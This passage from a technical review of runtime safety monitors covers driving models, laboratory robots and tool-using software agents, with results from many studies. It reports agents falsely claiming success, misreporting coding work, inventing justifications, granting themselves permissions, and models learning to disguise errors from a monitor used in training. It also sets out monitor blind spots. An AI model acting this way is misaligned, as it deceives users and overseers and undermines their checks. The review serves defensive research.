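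A calculated check did worse on the same trajectories. It raised an alarm if another road user was inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. At 15 metres per second, that area is 30 metres long and widens by up to 6 metres on each side. The check flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 33 of the 91 safe ones. It is crude and ignores the planned path, and Yu and colleagues caution that better safety monitors might outperform theirs.

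The researchers also collected 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, all with reliable reasoning. Five of them were consistent with the text. The monitors with lane-relative evidence flagged 7 to 10 of the 15.

All these results exclude the third of the pairs with unreliable reasoning, which people had removed by hand. Those pairs contained 8 of the benchmark's 17 unsafe trajectories. A car on the road would need to recognise such reasoning automatically, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work. Otherwise, the monitor could approve a dangerous plan because it matches a dangerous intention, such as overtaking into oncoming traffic.

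### Training for agreement between reasoning and action

Developers can also train a driving model so that its reasoning and trajectory agree. *Alpamayo-R1* does this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. A set of rules extracts the intended manoeuvre from the reasoning and the actual one from the trajectory. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect of adding different rewards to a small version of the model.

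| What training rewarded | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement | Average position error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but worsened the agreement. Adding the agreement reward fixed this and made the trajectories more accurate. However, close encounters with other road users fell substantially only when training also rewarded safety.

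In *WorkDrive* (2026), which covers driving through roadworks, similar training raised agreement from 80.2% to 100% and cut the collision rate from 11.5% to 7.0%. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the training rewarded agreement directly. The score also covers only steering. The check infers steering from the path's average curvature, which alone can't distinguish a turn from a bend in the road.

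Yu and colleagues' label-matching monitor is a reconstruction of the *Alpamayo-R1* reward, and its details may differ from the original. It missed 17 of the 26 inconsistent pairs, all of which came from a model that had been through this kind of training. This is a general risk of training against a monitor, because the errors that remain tend to be the ones the monitor misses.

A model can also drive better without reasoning better. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. A person judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

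The researchers then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether the description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the manoeuvre follows from the justification, and the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They used its scores as a reward in training another driving model. On German roads, which were not in the training data, all the steps were consistent with one another in 61% of outputs, compared with 43% when training rewarded only accurate trajectories. The average position error was about 4% larger.

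They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both words and movement 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five correct scenes and about three.

Even if the reasoning matched the movement perfectly, that would not prove that the reasoning caused the movement. A model could generate its trajectory first and then a justification to match, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their critic cannot rule this out. In that case, agreement would be weak evidence that the plan is right, because the justification would not be independent of the plan.

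Training for agreement may also weaken a model's causal reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect after its additional training, and names the agreement reward as a probable cause. This is a hypothesis, because the same training also rewarded other things.

### Laboratory rules as guards on a robot

Rewards encourage a model to respect a constraint but do not guarantee that it will. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based programs outside the driving model. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies that approach to laboratory robots, using safety rules that people have already written.

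One such rule for hydrochloric acid is that it must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. A language model translates the rule into fixed fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
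| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

An ordinary program compiles these fields into a guard that sits between the robot's controller and its arm. When the controller sends a command to pour acid into a beaker, the guard looks up the beaker's contents and blocks the command if they include bleach. No language model runs while the robot is working, so the guard can check every step. LabGuard also keeps the arm inside a fixed workspace and limits each joint to 80% of its maximum speed.

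Yang and colleagues tested the guards on 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios. The guards caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and raised 7 false alarms. Guards compiled from human translations of the rules caught 54 and raised 4 false alarms. The 16 they missed involved hazards for which LabGuard has no type of guard, such as heat from a chemical reaction. Better translation could therefore help the original guards catch about 13 of the 29 scenarios they missed, but the rest require new kinds of check.

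The paper also reports that unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes with guards from an untrained translator and 23.8% with guards from the final one. This comparison does not include robots without guards, so it does not measure how much safer guards make a robot.

In simulated laboratory tasks, the guards intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps and did not reduce the robot's success rate. The guard system itself counted the violations in these runs, so the count would omit any hazard the system could not detect. In a separate pouring test designed to provoke mistakes, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. Simple calculated limits on the arm's position and speed cut them to 0.9 on their own.

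All the tests took place in simulation, where the program has an exact record of what each container holds. In a real laboratory, the guard would approve pouring acid into a beaker of bleach if its records listed the beaker as empty.

### Constraints defined by example images

A robot that works from camera images may have no such records. The method in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* lets an engineer use example images to define a condition, such as "the gripper is holding the object". A pretrained network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and images with similar content tend to get similar lists. The condition holds if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of an example. Engineers can then combine conditions with operators such as "always" and "eventually", as in the formulas for object detectors.

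Suppose the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped, and the engineer supplies pictures of an open gripper beside it. In the researchers' worked example, the threshold is 0.409:

| Frame | Distance to the nearest example | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

The margin turns negative in frame 15, when the gripper grasps the object, and the monitor raises an alarm.

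The threshold has no natural unit, so engineers have to set it from labelled recordings. They can choose the value with the highest F1. Alternatively, to avoid missing the condition when it holds, they can note the largest distance in each recording at which the condition was still true. With 19 recordings, setting the threshold to the 18th smallest of these distances gives at least a 90% probability of recognising every true case in a new recording made under the same conditions.

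This guarantee makes a monitor safer only if the condition describes the danger. A looser threshold makes the monitor less likely to miss a danger when the condition is "the car is near the obstacle", but more likely to miss a drop when the condition is "the gripper is holding the object".

In three simulated tasks with robot arms, the method's average F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative, but it scored only 0.59 on one sorting task. On five recordings of real robots, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model. The monitor got the order of the steps right in four of the five recordings. It failed on the other because different steps had similar embeddings, which is the method's main weakness. No threshold can separate a held object from one lying just below the gripper if the network gives them nearly the same embedding.

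The real-robot test may also have been easier than the task the method is meant for. The researchers labelled an object as held whenever the gripper was closed far enough, so a gripper closed on nothing would also count as holding an object. High agreement with those labels therefore does not show that the monitor would notice a dropped object.

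## Checks on software agents that use tools

A software agent is easier to observe than a robot because each of its tool calls is a structured message, with a name, arguments and a result, that the program running the agent can log. A monitor can therefore test the agent's *trace*, the recorded sequence of its observations, messages and actions, without recognising anything in an image.

### Four checks on a refund agent

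Suppose an airline's agent has three tools, for looking up, cancelling and refunding bookings. A customer asks the agent to cancel her $240 booking and return the money. The airline pays refunds only for bookings it has cancelled.

| Check | Constraint | Example of a violation | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and range | The amount is a positive number up to $1,000 | A refund of −$240 | The call |
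| Precondition | The refund is no larger than the price paid | A refund of $420 | The call and the booking database |
| Order | A successful cancellation comes before the refund | A refund after the cancellation failed | Earlier calls and their results |
| Report against log | Every refund in the final message has a successful call behind it | "Your refund has been processed", with no refund call | The final message and the whole log |

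Each check catches an error that the ones above it miss. A refund of $420 is within the permitted range, but it exceeds what this customer paid. A refund of $240 after a failed cancellation is the right amount, but the customer still has her seat. If the agent never calls the refund tool, there is no call to reject, and the error appears only in the final message.

A formula can express the order check for each booking $b$:

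$$\neg\,\text{refund}(b)\;\;\mathcal{W}\;\;\text{cancelled}(b)$$

$\mathcal{W}$ means "weak until", so the formula allows no refund for $b$ until the airline has cancelled $b$, and none at all if it never does. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for a travel agent that must check the length of a trip before booking it. Its monitor tracks each route separately. Ours must likewise track each booking separately, because otherwise cancelling one booking would permit a refund for another. An agent that does nothing also satisfies the formula, so *MENTOR* adds duties that the agent must fulfil before it can finish.

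A precondition check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. A monitor should therefore take such facts from the customer's request or a database, never from an argument the agent filled in.

Tools can also fail. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition that relates its inputs to its results. A trace conforms if it satisfies every sequence rule and every call meets its precondition. Postconditions are not required, so a trace can conform even if a refund tool returned "done" without moving any money. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that got full marks on a benchmark because the database ended in the right state. A monitor that also checked procedure gave the run 85 out of 100, partly because the agent never confirmed that its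 changes went through.

### Rules that intervene before an action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that take effect before an agent acts. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) to someone who is not a family member (the condition), the user can be asked to approve the transfer (the response). Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action instead, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

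Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent instructed to run risky code. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. Of the other 89, 58 did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for, so at most 31 risky programs got through. However, reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about 83% of the flags were justified. In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task but reduced success on safe tasks from 59% to 54%. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are little evidence of how well the rules would catch unexpected risks.

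Later systems differ mainly in how much of the trace they use. Progent turns a policy into permissions for individual calls. *Sapien* (2026) describes allowed sequences of calls using an extended form of regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. It permits a call only if the calls so far, including that one, could still become an allowed sequence. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which checks the agent's complete plan before the first action.

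*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each pending tool call against the trace so far. The monitor converts raw calls into events with named values, and a language model translates the written rules into formulas about those events. A solver then tests the formulas and identifies any call that breaks one. The paper compares the monitor with three others on 152 real agent runs.

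| Monitor | Rule-breaking runs caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Judge model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

AgentSpec and Progent missed about half of the violations because the missed ones depended on earlier steps. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec did nearly as well as VIGIL. If only one run in a hundred broke a rule, VIGIL's precision would be about 9% and the judge's about 10%, so if either were used to interrupt work, most interruptions would be false alarms.

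VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average. Translating the rules took 4.05 seconds of that, and the solver's check took 0.27 seconds. A company could store and reuse the translation.

Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used published packages of instructions and tools. They confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. One problem was that NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a job to expensive processors. The researchers did not count the violations that VIGIL missed in these runs.

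### Blocking an error and finishing the task

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline agent whose tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had returned an error. They added four short programs, called gates, that compare each proposed change with the database. With the gates, the older model GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of the tasks, up from 29.6%, and GPT-5.2 completed 72%, up from 61%. The researchers repeated only the GPT-4o-mini test, and the gain was nearly the same.

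They also checked the precision of these gates and a fifth candidate by comparing each blocked call with the correct solution.

| What the gate checks | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| The number of passengers does not change | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Changes to the cheapest tickets follow the policy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
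| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage changes follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement. It was especially useful when a customer gave false information to get a cancellation, because the gate relied on the database. The agent handled that task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The baggage gate was also deterministic, but it was usually wrong.

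An agent still has to complete its task after a bad call is blocked. In one case, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. MENTOR therefore returns advice with each refusal, such as "check the distance first". It also uses the rules to work out whether the agent could still finish the task properly after a proposed call, and blocks the call if it couldn't.

Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five runs. For the model Gemma 4 on one set of company procedures, the share was 51% with no monitor, 72% with MENTOR, and 62% with AgentSpec. Two other monitors made the agent less reliable. The share fell to 47% with Progent and to 28% with DynaGuard, a judge model.

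### Comparing the final report with the log

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim success after failing. One told a customer that it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

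Coding agents also misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. These claims often accompany real work. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. In *AgentSWE* (2026), logs contradicted the agent's account in 13 of 33 completed runs of one type of task.

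*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes how to check such a claim: find the tool call that should support it, confirm that the call returned relevant data, and test whether the data support the claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector that works similarly, using GPT-6 Astra with guidance based on eleven common kinds of misreporting. Their baseline is the same model with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

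| | Bad claims caught | Precision | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 87% | 91% | 2.2% |
| Same model, simple request | 60% | 79% | 4.2% |

The test reports contained about six claims each, so if false alarms were independent, the detector would flag roughly 12% of reports in which every claim was sound. Some false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

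Judge models did much worse in Advani's study. He tried five models with five prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false success from real success. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false success reached 0.83 on new tasks. Yang and colleagues' detector uses a newer model, but its task is also easier because it compares individual claims with the log, whereas Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole task had succeeded.

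A report can also match the log and still be wrong, because a log can show that an agent passed a test but not that it was the right test. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the agents had no access to the real acceptance test, so they had to invent their own. Of 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement.

### A medical-evacuation agent and two independent engines

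A monitor can detect some violations only by combining several kinds of evidence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated military evacuation. An agent requests protective medical markings for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the cargo list, where a free-text note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each tool call is acceptable by itself, but together they misuse the medical markings.

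The researchers split the rules among three monitors. One covers space, including where aircraft may land and where patient records may go. The second covers order and deadlines, and the third covers the meaning of text. The system tries each call on a copy of the simulated world, takes the most serious of the monitors' verdicts, and carries out the call only if that verdict permits it.

They tested the system on 18 simulated traces containing 65 tool calls. Half of the traces led to a violation and half were harmless.

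| Monitor | Violations missed, of 9 | Harmless traces interrupted, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 7 | 0 |
| Best pair | 3 | 0 |
| All three, strictest setting | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for single calls, without memory | 6 | 3 |

The checks detected all nine violations, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 30%. The researchers also designed the violations with their own rules in mind. The checks took 5.2 microseconds per event on average, not counting the language model's running time.

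To test the order and deadline rules, they exported the traces to MonPoly, an existing program for checking such rules. MonPoly found violations at the same 6 of 32 moments as their own monitor. Another program, DejaVu, found five of the six. The version they used cannot measure elapsed time, so it missed an urgent evacuation that started too late.

This agreement is good evidence that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but it is no evidence that they are the right rules, because MonPoly received the same rules and the same list of events. If a rule omits a danger, both programs will miss it. The space and text rules also had no independent check.

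The researchers found several such problems themselves. Three tools could put a patient record in a forbidden location without triggering the space rule. The agent could also grant itself the permission that another rule required, and then release the record. The researchers then changed the system to record who issued each permission and ignore any issued by the agent. A third mistake blocked all 33 legitimate requests of one kind in a larger set of generated traces. Correcting it did not change the agreement with MonPoly, so comparing the results with MonPoly's could not have revealed the mistake.

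*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a larger scale, in which a rule checker agreed with a separately written program on all 200,000 random states. Both implemented the same policy, so the test could find programming mistakes but not a missing condition in the policy.

### From a few tools to open-ended work

An agent with three tools can go wrong in a limited number of ways. An agent that can run any command on a computer has no such list. Suppose that a monitor has a relevant rule for 60% of the agent's errors, that extraction is right 90% of the time, and that the rule then decides correctly 95% of the time. The share of errors caught is

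$$0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.51.$$

| Errors with a rule | Extraction right | Rule decides correctly | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| 30% | 90% | 95% | 26% |

At 60% coverage, even perfect extraction and decisions could not raise the catch rate above 60%. Published catch rates often don't account for coverage. For example, Li and colleagues selected many of their test runs because the instructions contained an enforceable rule, so VIGIL's 96% catch rate mostly measures extraction and decisions.

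Nobody knows what share of an open-ended agent's possible errors these checks cover, but *Brain API* (2026) offers partial evidence. A simple rule language that compares one field with one value could express only 3 of 49 real policies. Adding rules about every item in a list raised that to 28, or 57%. LabGuard similarly lacked a guard for heat from chemical reactions. Both examples include only known rules and hazards, so coverage of all possible errors must be lower.

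False alarms also accumulate over long runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of correct actions and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 correct actions is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} = 0.63.$$

The monitor would interrupt 63% of such runs. To interrupt no more than 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one action in 3,900.

Real alarms tend to cluster, since an agent may repeat a blocked call. In Reddy and colleagues' main test, the gates blocked 132 calls in 250 runs. Randomly scattered blocks would have affected about 41% of the runs, but the actual blocks affected 33%. With clustering, fewer runs are interrupted, but those runs have more interruptions. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per action still averages one false alarm per 200 actions.

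### Harm from many acceptable steps

A monitor with memory can catch a harmful sequence if someone has written a rule for it. Li and colleagues describe an agent that processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent estimated the camera's motion and used that estimate to pick out moving objects, but never validated the estimate. Each call was acceptable on its own, and the final file passed its format check. A rule that certain results must be validated before use was enough to identify the faulty step.

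Other harm comes from repetition. Suppose an airline's agent may make goodwill payments of up to $100 without approval, and a persistent customer gets forty payments of $90. Each payment is within the limit, but they total $3,600. A limit on the total would stop this, but the designer has to anticipate the problem and decide whether to add up payments by customer, bank card or week. A customer with several cards could get around a limit per card.

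The trace may also omit important steps. VIGIL missed a violation in which one script created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the check that the policy required in between. The trace contained only a call to run the script. As agents write and run more of their own programs, a list of tool calls shows less of what they do.

### Rules written by language models

One reply to the coverage problem is that language models can write far more rules than people can. In *ActPlane* (2026), a coding agent translated 607 written policies into rules for about 3 cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer. All the rules compiled within two attempts, which shows that the code was valid but not that it matched the policies.

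Tests of behaviour give more mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions and a few examples. On new cases, the rules stopped 87% of risky programs and 96% of risky household tasks, but prevented only five of eight traffic violations. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one against dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. In VIGIL, the translation of a rule about *bulk* calendar changes left out the word "bulk", so the rule raised an alarm when an agent moved one appointment.

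In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote checks for 823 rules that software projects set for contributors. Each check first determines whether its rule applies. If that test is too narrow, the check returns "inapplicable" and the violation is left out of the results, an omission that can be hard to notice.

Researchers have several ways to test the translations. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a program describes each generated rule in English without access to the original text, then compares its description with that text. *interwhen* (2026) produces a Lean proof that the checking program matches a formal specification, but a person must confirm that the specification matches the policy. MENTOR tests its rules on example traces that another model has labelled. Its results got worse with weaker translation models, and Anand and colleagues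 acknowledge that the process does not guarantee correct rules.

The monitor also needs a response when translation fails. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants that turns a rule into advice if it cannot validate the action the rule requires. This prevents invalid commands, but the system no longer enforces the rule.

Language models can therefore increase coverage where written policies exist and nobody has had time to turn them into code. The evidence does not cover unknown hazards, because in all these studies the models started from rules or risks that people had already described.

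### Narrower permissions

Designers can also restrict what the agent can do. For example, a refund tool could look up the price itself and reject any larger amount, so the monitor would not need a separate rule for that error. Reddy and colleagues found that gates did not help in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own conditions. With gates added, the success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, although a mistake in one gate probably contributed.

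Permissions help with coverage because they can block any action the designer has not approved. A missing rule then causes a false alarm instead of a missed error. This works well for a refund agent with three tools, but an open-ended agent regularly needs actions that nobody listed. In Li and colleagues' test, all 47 of Progent's false alarms came from harmless calls that were not on its list of permitted calls.

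One broad tool can undo the benefit of limits built into other tools. If an agent can run its own scripts with access to the payment system, a limit in the refund tool does not stop it from making a payment another way. Enforcing rules in the operating system, as ActPlane does, should expose more of a script's file operations, but it would not show whether a permitted payment was deserved.

### Judge models for what rules cannot express

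Judge models can try to apply instructions that have no exact test, such as "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction", both examples from *interwhen*. They can also consider actions that no rule mentions.

The results depend heavily on what the judge has to decide. DynaGuard made Gemma 4 less reliable, and Advani's judges were poor at recognising failed tasks. In Li and colleagues' test, the judge raised fewer false alarms than VIGIL but missed a third of the violations. Yang and colleagues' detector did better when it compared specific claims with specific records. Sapien takes a similar approach. It gives a language model only the conditions that need interpretation and uses an ordinary program to check the order of calls and compare their data.

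Kekatos and colleagues also limit what an uncertain verdict can trigger. Their text monitor searches for words from a fixed list, so different wording can evade it. The system treats a match in free text as only a presumed violation and, by default, refers the action to a person. Detecting one of the nine violating traces depended on such a match. The strictest setting, which blocks presumed violations automatically, stopped that trace without interrupting any of the nine harmless ones.

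## Combining checks and acting on an alarm

In the evacuation test, the best pair of monitors missed three of the nine violations. Adding the third monitor, which covered a different kind of rule, reduced the misses to zero. Combining two monitors that check for the same kind of error helps less, especially when they often miss the same errors.

### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first lets through, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If the second misses 75% of what the first lets through, together they miss 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. The second monitor catches 80% of all errors in both cases, so engineers can't tell from that figure alone how much it adds. They have to measure its catch rate on the errors the first one misses.

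False alarms also add up. The table uses 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and gives each monitor a false-alarm rate of 2%. In the overlapping cases, the monitors also share half of their false alarms.

| When the system raises an alarm | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor only | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Either monitor objects, independent | 96 | 392 | 20% |
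| Either monitor objects, overlapping | 85 | 297 | 22% |
| Both monitors object, independent | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Both monitors object, overlapping | 75 | 99 | 43% |

With two overlapping monitors, acting on either alarm catches only 5 more errors than using one monitor, and it adds 99 false alarms. Requiring both alarms is a good way to raise precision, but it helps much less if the same harmless outputs set off both monitors. With ten independent monitors, acting on any single alarm would flag 18% of correct outputs.

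### How much language models' errors overlap

Using a different company's model as the judge does not guarantee independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

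The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

These percentages apply only to questions that both models get wrong, so they are not miss rates. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the monitored model's. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the monitored model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the model's errors. At 87% agreement, it misses about 44%.

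A judge of this kind also raises a false alarm whenever it is wrong and the monitored model is right. Consistent with this, when Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to grade one another, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This makes it harder to use a small, cheap model to monitor a stronger one.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. An alarm on any disagreement would have caught at least about 90% of the majority's errors, because at least one model usually had the right answer when the majority was wrong. But it would also have flagged every correct majority answer that even one model disagreed with.

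Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If $n$ forecasts have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

If three models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, consulting all three reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and the paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

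### When agents review each other's work

Even a reviewer that could spot an error may not look for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible on the test data. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

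With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. Adding separate reviewers, having coders review one another, or having the manager review the work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

The teams' main problem was that nobody in particular was responsible for the finished program. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, or to fix a harmful result when they found one. In a statistical analysis across models, differences in how often agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification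 for everyone.

The same remedy was again the most reliable on a second task, a news recommender, but the agents' behaviour explained the gap less clearly. The study also did not directly measure catch rates. Because the two goals conflicted, a team that missed more sepsis cases may have given more weight to cost. Each team used only one model, so Srinivasan and colleagues could not test whether a different model would review better.

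### Training on a monitor's verdicts

As with the flicker check, the errors that survive training against a monitor are mostly ones it misses, which can sharply lower its catch rate. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which the monitor catches 80. Training then removes nine tenths of the errors it can catch, leaving 8 of those and the 20 it misses. Total errors fall from 100 to 28, a large improvement, but the monitor's catch rate falls from 80% to 29%.

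If alarms dropped from 80 to 8, errors would appear to have fallen by 90%, when they had actually fallen by 72%. Training can also teach a model to disguise its errors instead of avoiding them. Researchers have observed this when a monitor's verdict was part of a language model's reward.

Training on alarms can still be worthwhile. An error that no longer occurs doesn't need a monitor, and both Kang and colleagues' retrained detector and the driving models rewarded for matching their words to their movements improved. It is sensible, though, to keep at least one other check out of training. The table continues the example with a second monitor that also caught 80 of the original 100 errors.

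| Monitor | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 80% | 29% |
| Held back, with independent misses | 80% | 80% |
| Held back, missing three quarters of what the first misses | 80% | 45% |

A held-back monitor is therefore most useful when it relies on different evidence from the monitor used in training. Developers who train a detector on flicker alarms could hold back a comparison with lidar, which can detect a car that the camera misses in every frame. A second flicker check with a different time limit would be a poor choice because it relies on the same evidence as the first.

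A monitor kept out of training also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose which model to release. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and picks the one with the fewest alarms is selecting for errors that the monitor misses. The effect is weaker than that of training against the monitor directly, but it grows with the number of versions. Developers can check whether the monitor still works by testing it on a small set of human-labelled outputs that nobody uses for selection.

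### What to do after an alarm

Each response to an alarm depends on something outside the monitor:

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Someone who reads the log, and an error that can wait | The harm happens first |
| Correct the output | A replacement more reliable than the original | A right answer becomes wrong |
| Retry with feedback | A specific complaint and a limit on attempts | A wrong answer eventually passes |
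| Ask a person | Time, attention and enough information to decide | The person approves by habit or answers too late |
| Fall back | Behaviour that is safe without the doubtful output | The system stops needlessly, or in a dangerous place |

The right response also depends on the cause of the error. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor can help when a camera is damaged, but not when the camera works and the scene is unusual, as with an overturned lorry. A network can't correctly classify an object that fits none of its categories, so the response should not depend on getting a better label. For example, the vehicle should slow down for the unidentified object rather than run the same classifier again.

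Retrying is risky on hard questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only 10% of the time, and a monitor stops 80% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. On a single attempt, the user gets a wrong answer 18% of the time, a right one about 10% of the time, and no answer otherwise. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, and each attempt is independent, the user always gets an answer, but it is wrong 65% of the time. Useful feedback would improve those odds by making later attempts more accurate. After a few failures, it is usually better to withhold the answer or ask a person.

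A fallback has to fit the situation too. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor can measure the distance to both but can't tell them apart. A car that stopped for everything the sensor detected wouldn't need a neural network, but it would stop too often to be of much use.

### When a doubtful alarm justifies action

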